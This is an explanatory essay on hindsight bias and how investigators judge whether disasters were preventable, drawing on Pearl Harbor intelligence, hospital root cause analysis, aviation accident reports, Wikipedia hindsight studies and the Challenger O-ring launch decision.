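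False warnings can be specific too. In November 1997 a man walked into the US embassy in Nairobi and described a plot to blow up the building. Al-Qaeda bombed it in August 1998, killing 213 people. The warning was specific, but Gladwell reports that the man failed a polygraph test and had told similar, groundless stories to other embassies in Africa. Dahl's list of failed plots can show that specific intelligence often came before a success, but not how often such intelligence is wrong, because the list would leave out tips about plots that never existed. Without that number, officials can't tell how much to trust a specific warning.

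Wohlstetter and Dahl disagree less about Pearl Harbor than they first seem to. In terms of signal detection, Wohlstetter describes overlapping curves for signal and noise and advises living with the overlap, while Dahl wants to collect information that moves the curves apart. But neither finds enough in the November reports to single out Hawaii, which undermines the inquiry's claim that someone should have concluded that Pearl Harbor was a likely target.

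### Recalculating Pearl Harbor

One can also ask how probable the evidence made an attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models the decision that faced Navy analysts in the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The model's only evidence after November 26 is radio silence from the Japanese carriers, and it does not include the day-by-day contents of intercepted messages.

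They began with the carriers' likely target. They estimated from American documents of the time that analysts would have given Oahu a 6.2 percent chance and Manila Bay, in the Philippines, 55.3 percent. Two developments in late November, the breakdown of talks with Japan and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming, raised the estimates to 9.5 percent for Oahu and 85.5 percent for Manila Bay.

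Blum and Paté-Cornell then divided the Pacific into triangles 648 nautical miles on a side and placed the carriers at Sasebo, in Japan, on November 26. Every half day the imaginary fleet could stay where it was or move to a neighboring triangle, with moves toward its target more likely. They set the probability that American listeners would hear nothing from the fleet at 80 percent in Japanese home waters or the open ocean, 50 percent near the possible targets, and 20 percent near the Mandate islands of the central Pacific, where analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. After each silent half day, the model used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the fleet's position and target.

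Real analysts took the silence to mean that the carriers were in port. In the model, continued silence slowly makes Manila Bay a less likely target and a more distant one such as Oahu more likely, because a fleet that had left for Manila at once should have arrived. By December 6 the model still gives only a 2.5 percent chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days, so even an analyst who reasoned perfectly from these assumptions would have been surprised.

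Yet under the same model, an alert for Oahu was justified on December 2, when the probability of an attack there was too small to show on Blum and Paté-Cornell's graph. They set the cost of an alert at 1/100,000 of the loss from a successful surprise attack there, so by the Hand formula even a tiny probability is enough. They conclude that warnings should reflect the consequences of each possible attack, not only which attack is most likely.

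How well this result applies to 1941 depends on costs that nobody recorded at the time. The two researchers searched senior officials' papers for them, found none, and supplied their own, which they justified by their "sense of history". Their ratio of the cost of an alert to the loss from an attack looks very low. If the loss at Pearl Harbor was worth $10 billion, an alert would cost $100,000, which is not much for sending a fleet to sea and interrupting its training. Still, the recommendation has some room for error. On December 5 the model gives about a 0.5 percent chance of an attack on Oahu within four days, so by the Hand formula alone an alert would have been worthwhile at up to 500 times their price, or $50 million in this illustration. It would not have been worthwhile at $100 million, which is 1 percent of the loss.

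The model also leaves out the difficulty that Wohlstetter emphasized, because it assumes that the carriers will attack their target sooner or later. An alert can therefore be premature but never false. Blum and Paté-Cornell did not run the model on other tense weeks of 1941 to see how often it would have sent the fleet to sea needlessly. The model ignores the fake radio traffic that Japan broadcast to hide the carriers' departure. Frank dates the Navy's loss of contact with the carriers to November 17, and if he is right, the starting position at Sasebo was already a guess.

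Blum and Paté-Cornell also built their model knowing that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor. They took Japan's possible objectives from a July 1941 Army analysis that does not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu as a target because later reports said that Japan might act "unpredictably", which they read as a euphemism for attacking the Pacific Fleet. That reading may well be right, but knowing the outcome makes this sort of detail stand out. They acknowledge most of this and call the exercise illustrative.

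Their work separates two claims that the inquiry's verdict combines. On the evidence available, Pearl Harbor was probably not a likely target, but an attack there may still have been likely enough to justify a precaution that required few resources.

### The last hour

By the morning of December 7, the evidence was much better. Frank examines three warnings that American forces received within hours of the attack, which began at about 7:55, and treats them differently.

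Around 6:45, radar picked up two unidentified aircraft, which were Japanese scouts. Frank thinks two aircraft would not have set off a major alarm even if the defenders had been more alert. At about the same time, the destroyer *Ward* sank a small submarine near the harbor entrance and reported it by radio. The duty officer at fleet headquarters asked for verification instead of sounding a general alarm. That was a natural response because earlier submarine reports there had come to nothing, including one that same night that searchers had wrongly dismissed as false.

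At 7:02, two privates at a radar station on the north of the island saw the largest echo they had ever seen. About 15 minutes later they reached Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was at the information center only for training. Tyler remembered that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due that morning from roughly the same direction, and took no action.

The B-17s were a good explanation for an echo from the north, but not for one this large. About a dozen were due, and the privates could tell that the echo came from at least 50 aircraft. They did not mention this to Tyler, and he did not tell them how many he expected. One question over the telephone would have taken almost no effort and would have separated the warning from the noise.

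Frank estimates that the echo should have produced a full alarm at least 20 minutes before the first bombs. Battleships at sea needed only 8 to 10 minutes to get ready, so even less prepared ships should have had their crews at the guns in time. The Army's antiaircraft batteries and fighters would probably still have been getting ready. The warning could have reduced the losses, but it came too late to stop the attack.

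## How investigations and written accounts produce a cause

After a disaster, investigators have to turn warnings, logs and interviews into an account of why it happened. They usually work backwards from the accident, asking what led to it, then what led to that, until they reach something they are willing to call the cause. The events they identify did come before the accident, but so did many others, and the investigators choose which to trace at each step and where to stop.

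### Asking "why" five times

Hospitals call this search root cause analysis, a family of methods that began in engineering and spread to health care in the 1990s, according to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, has required it after serious incidents since 1995, as *Rebuilding trust in just culture* notes. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* gives the usual definition of a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. An investigator who names a root cause is therefore making a counterfactual claim, which is close to claiming that the incident was preventable.

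One popular technique, which came from Toyota, is the "five whys". The investigator asks why the accident happened, asks why again about the answer, and treats the fifth answer as the root cause. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, applies it to a patient who received another patient's medicine, and shows that three teams could reasonably produce three different chains:

| Why? | First team | Second team | Third team |
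|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody checked the wristband | The wristband was missing | Patients with similar names shared a room |
| 2 | The wristband was missing | The ward's wristband printer was broken | Staff could not rearrange the beds |
| 3 | The ward's wristband printer was broken | The hospital system had bought an unreliable printer | There were too few nurses for the influx of patients |
| 4 | A label had jammed | It had a poor process for buying "non-clinical" equipment | Nurses had caught norovirus |
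| 5 | The printer was badly designed | People did not see such equipment as critical to safety | Staff had neglected slow infection-control routines |
| 6 | | | The culture was to "just get the job done" |

All of these answers could be true of the same incident, but the first team would replace the printer, the second would change how the hospital buys equipment, and the third, which needed a sixth "why", would try to change how staff approach their work.

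Card also presents a cause tree, a diagram that follows every branch instead of one. The tree for this incident has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a single chain that ends in one root cause offers less than 3 percent of the possible places to intervene. The last answer in a chain is also not necessarily the best place to intervene. For example, a barcode reader that blocks a medicine until the nurse scans the right wristband would work whatever had gone wrong with the printer.

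A cause tree is a clear improvement, but investigators still build it from one bad outcome. They learn that the ward was short of nurses that day, but not how often it was short of nurses without anyone receiving the wrong medicine.

### Where the search stops

Investigators have no rule for deciding when an answer is deep enough. The printer's bad design had causes too, and a determined team could go on to examine the manufacturer's budget. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that people tend to stop when they reach a cause that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation and that they know how to fix.

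Looking for causes until something fixable turns up is a sensible habit for anyone trying to prevent the next accident, but investigators who do this will nearly always name something fixable. An accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented would therefore lead to much the same kind of report as one caused by gross neglect.

Investigators may also stop early for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) point out in *The problem with root cause analysis* that hospitals usually investigate themselves, using local staff instead of specialists, with deadlines of 45 days in the United States and 60 in Britain. Teams may settle on "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out anything the hospital cannot change or would prefer not to discuss.

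Peerally and colleagues describe a cataract patient who received the wrong lens. Two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and the other by the surgeon. The investigators named the extra lens and a failed double check as the causes. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double checks, and a protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital selected and implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

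The error happened again once, but the new protocol may still have prevented others. However, the protocol did not make the error any harder to commit once a surgeon had picked up the wrong lens. This kind of remedy is common. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that root cause analyses most often led to training and reminders of existing policy.

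Even a long investigation by specialists has to stop tracing causes at some point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ends a major investigation with a list of findings and a statement of "probable cause". After an Asiana Airlines jet crashed while landing at San Francisco in July 2013, the NTSB reached 30 conclusions, including that the crew "mismanaged the airplane's vertical profile". Others cleared the aircraft's engines, the controllers and the pilots' qualifications. Johan Bergström, who runs a master's program in safety at Lund University, criticizes several of the conclusions in a talk that Adaptive Capacity Labs transcribed. He thinks this procedure treats an accident as the result of a broken part, so investigators who have ruled out the machinery are left with the pilots as that part.

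Bergström admits at the end that he picked 8 of the 30 conclusions to suit his argument. The selection matters because the NTSB also named contributing factors, including the complexity of the automatic flight controls and how poorly Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them. Those findings partly explain why the pilots were confused, which is what he wanted the investigators to do.

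### "Could have", "should have" and "hurry"

Sidney Dekker, a former professor of human factors, made this criticism most fully in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002). The paper identifies three ways hindsight distorts accident reports, with examples from actual reports.

The first is to use a counterfactual as an explanation. A USAir jet crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994 after flying into windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The NTSB wrote that it "could have overcome the windshear encounter" if the crew had held the nose up at 15 degrees, set a specified thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that such statements can help people find countermeasures, but objects that they describe a flight that did not happen and don't explain why the pilots flew the way they did. They also present continuous work as a series of choices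 in which the crew seems to have chosen wrongly each time, though the pilots may not have noticed that there was a choice to make.

Investigators also judge people by a standard they looked up afterward. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, turned off course and hit a mountain. Colombian investigators wrote that one of the pilots had made a computer entry "without having verified that it was the correct selection", contrary to procedures. Dekker argues that anyone who searches the manuals after an accident will find a rule somebody broke, because everyday work departs from written procedures on uneventful flights too.

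Finding a critical instrument reading after a crash is much like finding a critical intercept after Pearl Harbor. Boeing listed the indications that should have alerted the Cali crew to the turn, including the map display, the bank angle and the moving heading indicators. Those displays were available, but two busy pilots would not necessarily have noticed them.

Dekker's remaining example is the Cali accident report, which attributes the crew's errors to hurry. The flight had left Miami almost two hours late. At 9:26 p.m. the captain asked the first officer to keep the speed up during the descent. More than ten minutes later, a controller offered the crew a more direct runway, and they accepted it in a four-second exchange. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context, and that the investigators treated them all as evidence of a single state of mind.

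This seems too strong. When the captain asked about the new runway, the first officer answered, "we'll have to scramble to get down. We can do it." That is good evidence that the crew was hurrying when it mattered, and it was recorded before anyone knew how the flight would end. The captain's earlier request is much weaker evidence, because pilots on late flights presumably often ask for speed. Recordings of late flights that landed safely would help show whether this crew was unusually hurried.

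The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand warns investigators that if they write "the pilot should have" or "the engineer could have", they are judging with hindsight. The warning is a useful prompt to go back and ask why, but it is a poor test for bias because it would flag "the FAA could have moved the helicopter route" along with the worst speculation.

The authority also recommends a substitution test. If another pilot with the same skill and experience could have made the same error, the investigator should look for a fault in the system. But almost any pilot *could* make almost any error. Investigators would learn more by asking how many pilots out of a hundred would have made it.

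### A true counterfactual that settles little

The statement "If the nurse had checked the wristband, the patient would not have received the wrong medicine" may be true, but it does not explain why the nurse skipped the check or show that the hospital should have insisted on it.

In a hypothetical hospital, nurses give 100,000 doses a year and skip the check for 30,000 of them. Ten doses go to the wrong patient, and nine of those are unchecked. The error rate is 9 in 30,000 without the check and 1 in 70,000 with it. If the check accounts for the whole difference, making it every time would prevent between eight and nine errors a year, so the claim that checking would have prevented most of the errors is well supported.

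Nurses skipped the wristband check 30,000 times, and 29,991 of those doses went to the right patient. An investigator who concludes only that "the nurse failed to check" has described something that happens about 80 times a day. To explain the skipped check, the investigator has to find out why nurses there routinely skip it. Perhaps the wristbands are often missing, or the wards are short of staff.

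Whether the hospital should have enforced the check depends on its cost. If each check takes a minute, the missing checks would take 500 hours a year. At $60 an hour that is $30,000, or about $3,500 for each error prevented. Under the Hand formula, the hospital should have enforced the check if the average error does more than $3,500 of harm. If nearly all of these errors are harmless, it may have been right not to, even though it is still true that the check would have prevented the error.

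Card's paper describes a remedy that worked but was abandoned. Midges swarmed to the lights of the Lincoln Memorial in Washington at dusk and spattered its walls, and the water that workers used to wash them off was damaging the stone. Safety trainers often tell this story about the wrong monument and add a chain of spiders and pigeons that did not matter. Turning on the lights an hour later cut the number of midges by about 85 percent, but tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and officials went back to the earlier time. If a piece of the memorial had later fallen on someone, investigators would have found that officials had knowingly dropped a tested and almost free precaution, but they might not have found the complaints.

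Dekker explains why people act as they do with the principle of local rationality, which holds that what people do makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and limited attention. The principle is a good starting point for interviews, but it can't show that what people did was reasonable. An engineer who meets a deadline by signing for an inspection that never took place is also doing something that makes sense at the time. Whether that was reasonable depends, as under the Hand formula, on what the engineer should have known and done.

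### What investigators look for

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks that investigations start to go wrong before anyone collects evidence, because "what you look for is what you find". Every method of investigation rests on a model of how accidents happen, which people rarely examine. Investigators who use a domino model look for the first event in a chain, for example, while those who use a barrier model look for gaps in the defences. Hollnagel also thinks the causes that investigators favour have changed over time, from technology to human error and then to safety management.

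The two international reports on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster fit this claim. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency first put most of the blame on the reactor's operators, who had broken rules and switched off safety systems. In its 1992 report, the group gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods, and to how the control room presented information to the operators. But the group had also received new evidence, because Soviet officials had not fully disclosed the design flaws in 1986. A new way of thinking about accidents therefore cannot fully explain the change.

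Hollnagel's own model has the same difficulty. He thinks people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency, so their work varies, and accidents happen when these ordinary variations combine in unexpected ways. An investigator who adopts this view will find variations and trade-offs because they are everywhere. An investigator who follows Dekker and asks why an action made sense will also generally find a reason. Dekker calls any reconstruction of a past state of mind an approximation that new evidence may overturn. He asks investigators to record each step from the raw timeline to their conclusion so that others can check it.

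An unconfirmed theory can also distort investigators' memory of their doubts. Von der Beck surveyed people days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, and again a year later, when searchers had still not found the plane. The 58 people asked to recall their first estimates had given a technical failure an average chance of 21 percent, but a year later they remembered giving it 41 percent. In a separate group that gave its current opinion, the figure had risen from 20 to 50 percent. There was no new information about what had happened on board, so people were adjusting their memories to fit a guess. If investigators do the same, a team that settles on a cause in the first month may sincerely recall having suspected it from the first day.

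### What happens in print

Most people learn why a disaster happened from accounts written later, often by people who never saw the evidence. Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2018) tested such accounts for hindsight bias using Wikipedia, which keeps every old version of its articles. The full paper appears in the dissertation of von der Beck, a member of the team.

One study covered 33 events, including elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports results and scientific discoveries. For each event, it used three versions of a German Wikipedia article, from just before the event, just after it and eight weeks later. A computer program counted words related to causes, certainty, insight and similar ideas. Ten coders who did not know the study's purpose rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each version suggested that the event would happen. The coders also counted phrases that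 openly expressed hindsight, such as "it was not surprising that".

The three measures gave different results. The share of hindsight-related words rose slightly, from 3.15 percent before the event to 3.49 percent eight weeks after it, with no clear difference between kinds of event. Phrases that openly expressed hindsight were rare and did not increase. The coders' ratings rose only for disasters, and only in the versions from eight weeks afterward.

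Only six of the events were disasters, and the rise was barely statistically significant. The coders' hindsight could also have inflated it, but that would not explain why the first versions written after the disasters, which also reported what had happened, scored no higher than those written before them. The later versions added an explanation, as causal model theory would predict.

However, an article can become more suggestive without becoming worse. Eight weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the English article on the power plant included previously known facts that the earlier version had left out, such as the risks of that type of reactor. A good encyclopedia would have included them before the accident. The article becomes biased if editors add only facts that point toward the accident, but the coders' ratings cannot distinguish such selective additions from ordinary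 improvements.

In an experiment, the same team avoided this problem by giving all 176 writers the same eleven invented newspaper clippings about a dam in Spain, some reassuring and some worrying. The researchers told only some of the writers that the dam had later collapsed. Everyone then wrote an article following Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources. Raters judged how strongly the articles suggested a disaster, scoring those by people who knew of the collapse 2.49 out of 5 and the others 1.92. Writing in groups of three made no difference.

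Distorted articles may then influence their readers. In another experiment, 135 people read about a hydroelectric station in Siberia where an accident had killed 75 workers in 2009. Those who read the later Wikipedia article rated the accident more inevitable than those who read only a short notice about it (d = 0.62). They also rated it more likely and more foreseeable, but chance could explain those differences.

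In 2017 von der Beck and other researchers reported two studies in which people read the Fukushima plant article either as it stood before the accident or as it stood eight weeks after. Among 446 readers from six countries, the later version raised the judged likelihood of the accident by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, and its foreseeability by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale. It had no effect on how inevitable the accident seemed. The second study had 144 readers, with these averages:

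| | Earlier article | Later article |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (1–11), American readers | 6.69 | 7.80 |
| Likelihood (1–11), Vietnamese readers | 4.88 | 5.19 |
| Foreseeability (1–5), American readers | 2.69 | 3.54 |
| Foreseeability (1–5), Vietnamese readers | 3.30 | 3.43 |

Only the American readers changed their judgments significantly. The studies show that the later article made the accident look more predictable, but not that it moved readers further from a fair estimate, because nobody had asked them about the plant before 2011.

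In later research on a state election, individuals showed hindsight bias after the result, but the Wikipedia articles about it did not. The researchers also controlled for the raters' own hindsight bias. Wikipedia's requirement for verifiable sources may keep out many claims that "everyone knew". But elections were among the kinds of event for which the coders had already found no bias. For disasters, many reliable sources explain the outcome, and a writer can cite them accurately while leaving out everything that pointed the other way.

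### The defense of counterfactuals

Several prominent safety researchers accept much of this criticism but still think investigators should say what would have prevented an accident. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and longtime safety adviser at ICI, wrote that blaming an accident on human failing is about as helpful as blaming a fall on gravity. He was even wary of the word "cause", because it tempts people to list things they can do nothing about. He preferred to ask what could prevent the next accident. Answering that question requires a counterfactual, as Dekker accepts in his concession about countermeasures.

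Counterfactuals can also lead beyond the person nearest the accident. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins studied the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, which killed two workers. He counted something as a cause if the explosion would not have happened without it, and traced such causes from the control room up to the company and the government. Esso had blamed its operators, but a royal commission blamed the company for not training them to understand the danger and for never carrying out a systematic hazard study it had planned for that part of the plant.

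Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticizes simple root-cause explanations. Card quotes her view that the five whys method "leads to the least amount of learning from events". But she also defends the close study of failures against Hollnagel's proposal to pay more attention to what goes right. Her method, CAST, asks both what each level of an organization should have done to control the hazard and why the people there acted as they did.

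Kletz also argued that accidents recur from similar causes because organizations forget. He collected examples for decades, and his 1993 book *Lessons from Disaster* contains many of them. They show that organizations forget, but not how often, because someone who knows about a disaster can usually find an earlier one that resembles it. A specific repetition in the same place, like the second wrong lens, is much better evidence. It also strengthens the claim that the later accident was preventable, because nobody can say the hazard was still unknown. If a working remedy also existed, the second accident was a failure to adopt it, even though the first may have happened because people didn't know enough.

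Giving up blame also carries a danger. If everyone's actions made sense to them at the time, so did those of the executive who postponed the hazard study, and we can't say that anyone should have used a precaution they knew about. Peerally and colleagues believe that most errors come from defects in the system, but that it is "clearly wrong to write accountability out of the picture" when investigators find blatant neglect. They also describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that no one is responsible for fixing it.

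Critics can answer with cases in which people were blamed without adequate evidence. In 1994 a Royal Air Force helicopter hit a hillside in Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard, and reviewing officers found the two pilots grossly negligent. Dekker complains that the inquiry never looked seriously at reports of the helicopters' controls moving without a command. The British government set the finding aside in 2011 because the evidence did not support it.

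Most of the evidence on both sides consists of such cases, which each side chose for itself. The critics also have the experiments on hindsight bias, but Dekker offers no evidence that investigations done his way prevent more accidents. Card finds little evidence that root cause analysis improves results in hospitals, as do Peerally and colleagues. The defenders can point to commercial aviation, where investigators have written "could have" and "failed to" for decades while flying became far safer. Better engines, navigation and training explain some of the improvement, so it doesn't prove that the reports worked, but it is evidence against the idea that such language stops an industry from learning. Hospitals borrowed their methods from industries like aviation and have achieved much less with them. Most hospitals also lack professional investigators, and few have strong incentives to follow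 up on recommendations. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45 to 70 percent of the actions their investigators propose.

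## The Challenger and Columbia accidents as test cases

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the center that managed the boosters, sums up the conclusion of William Rogers's presidential commission: managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent "a predictable accident". This is probably the best-known claim that a disaster was preventable.

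People who say the Challenger accident was preventable usually mean either that NASA could have waited for a warmer day or that it could have stopped flying until engineers had fixed the joint. The five statements behind a preventability claim do not hold equally well for both precautions.

### The joint and its O-rings

Each booster burned solid fuel inside steel cases about 12 feet across, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each "field joint", where two cases met, the rim of the upper case slid into a groove in the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, ran around the joint to hold in the gas. Putty shielded the O-rings from the heat.

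The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem with the booster joint to 1977. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had calculated that the pressure at ignition would squeeze the joint closed. When engineers pressurized a case with water, the joint opened instead, by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that this mattered much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, thought it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. In January 1979 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed, warning that the second O-ring could lose contact with the metal altogether, but the commission found no reply to it.

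NASA ranked shuttle parts by the worst that could happen if they failed. Criticality 1 meant the loss of the crew or the vehicle, and 1R meant the same for a part with a backup. In December 1982 Marshall moved the field joint from 1R to 1, because its managers now accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver the following March. He later told the commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

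By then gas had already eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches, on the second shuttle flight in November 1981, although the designers had expected no erosion. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted further erosion on the basis of that margin of about 5 percent. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

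Two flights in 1985 gave engineers reason to doubt this reasoning. In January, flight 51-C lifted off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch so far. Gas got past the first O-ring in a field joint on each booster and left soot that Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described as jet black. In April, on flight 51-B, the first O-ring in one of the nozzle joints, farther down the booster, never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, though Thiokol had predicted at most 0.070.

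Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded with a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until someone fixes the problem or shows that it will not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. On July 31 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Less than three weeks later, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that work on the seals should speed up but that it was safe to keep flying.

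### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall to around 20°F overnight. At 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, they joined a conference call with managers at Marshall and the launch site. They argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. Their evidence included the soot from flight 51-C and a 1985 bench test that imitated the opening joint. In the test, the O-ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not regained it after ten minutes.

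Robert Lund, the vice president Boisjoly had written to, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, backed him. Someone on the call objected that soot had also gotten past an O-ring on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had far more soot, but when listeners asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

Mulloy argued that the cold did not change the existing case for flying, which already assumed that only the first O-ring would work. He also had two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he would not launch against it.

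Thiokol's people asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. The officials who made the final launch decision never learned of the argument.

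### Two accounts of the decision

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers, at Marshall's urging, had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also described unrelenting pressure to fly more often.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and restated it in a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume. Like Dekker, she asks why the decisions made sense to the people who made them. Engineers expected anomalies on every flight. They analyzed the first erosion, found it tolerable and flew again, which set a precedent for accepting slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Flights with no damage came between the damaged ones, and the cold before flight 51-C looked like a freak event. Because people had followed the procedures, they believed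 the shuttle was safe.

The documents support Vaughan on how openly NASA accepted the erosion. Preflight reviews often recorded it, with measurements and a reason for going ahead. The people who opposed the launch had accepted it too. Boisjoly testified that the O-rings' ability to seal in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. Allan McDonald, who argued for a delay at the launch site that night, had asked NASA in December to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a fix was still some way off. Hardy also promised to respect a "no" from the contractor, which a manager knowingly risking the crew's lives would hardly have done.

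But NASA did not follow its own rules as closely as Vaughan's account implies. Marshall left the O-ring erosion of November 1981 out of its tracking system. Its managers were required to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's managers in Houston but did not. Five days before Challenger's launch, someone marked the O-ring problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

Marshall and Thiokol paperwork also kept listing the field joint as 1R for more than three years after NASA dropped the R. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) treats the 1R listing as an official demotion to a lower risk, which would fit Vaughan's theory. The documents in the Rogers Commission report point to a mistake instead. Marshall's head of quality assurance called it "a sheer quality escape", NASA jargon for a lapse.

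The commission also gives the better account of the night before the launch. Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but Lund testified that this time they were trying to prove that it was not, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly remembered it the same way.

The evidence of schedule pressure on the call is weaker. Boisjoly inferred it from the tone of the discussion, and the senior vice president who had spoken to Lund said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. Mulloy admitted saying something like "when do you want me to launch, next April?" but said he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a flight. He told the Rogers Commission that the public picture of the evening "at best may be misleading".

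All of this testimony came from people who knew the shuttle had exploded. Marshall's director and the launch director both said they would have opposed the launch if they had known more. They may well have believed this, but their statements are weak evidence of what they would have done. The memos, the charts and the fax that Kilminster sent that night are more reliable because people wrote them before the explosion.

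Vaughan and the commission disagree mostly about why the Challenger launch went ahead. *NASA Cultures* says that Vaughan also considers the accident preventable, because the long history of O-ring erosion gave NASA so many chances to step in.

### The temperature data from 23 flights

The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. One pair of boosters sank, leaving 23 flights with O-rings to inspect. On seven of these, gas had burned or heated O-rings in the field joints. During the calls on January 27, managers compared the temperatures of damaged flights only, which ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Adding the 16 undamaged flights gives a very different impression:

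| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. Leaving out the undamaged flights is the same error as judging an alarm only by the attack it failed to detect.

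Another change could have explained the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the O-rings to check for leaks. Early in 1984 they raised the pressure for the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which could blow holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. All four cold flights came after this change. But among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones about once in 90 times.

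Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a curve to the data from the 23 flights. If p is the chance that gas damages any one of the six first O-rings in the field joints, and T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, then

log [p / (1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

This gives each O-ring about a 14 percent chance of damage at 60°F and 82 percent at 31°F, the temperature at *Challenger*'s launch. Damage did not necessarily lead to disaster, since all four cold flights had landed safely. To estimate the chance of disaster, the three statisticians included the further steps needed for gas to get past both O-rings. They put the probability of catastrophic failure at at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F.

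These numbers are less precise than they look. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's last, so the estimate assumes that the curve still holds at temperatures where no shuttle had flown. Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F with no damage to the joints, although the formula predicts several damaged O-rings in those firings. The firings were poor tests because workers had reworked the putty by hand beforehand, but Mulloy could fairly mention them.

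Temperature was also easier to pick out after the accident. The commission lists several other things that had changed as the damage increased, including the brand of putty, how workers applied it, how often cases had flown before and which company assembled the boosters. An analyst who tried ten irrelevant variables would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one pattern so strong that it would arise by chance only 1 time in 90. In the nozzle joints, leak-check pressure looked like a more likely cause than temperature, because 7 of 8 flights had damage there after the pressure reached 200 pounds.

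However, Thiokol's engineers had suspected temperature before the accident. In February 1985 the company told NASA in writing that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by" (gas getting past an O-ring) on flight 51-C, and it ran the bench test on cold rubber soon afterward. So the engineers had named temperature as a cause, and had a physical reason for it, almost a year before *Challenger* exploded. But they didn't press the point consistently, and Thiokol's presentation to Marshall that September left temperature out.

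### What the engineers could have plotted

Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right answer but presented it badly. He plotted a score for O-ring damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. His graph also marks the temperature forecast for the launch, far to the left of every other point, which makes the danger look obvious.

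Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. Some of the temperatures were not available to them, and Tufte mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures. They also objected that his score measured the wrong thing, because it combined blow-by, which the engineers feared, with erosion.

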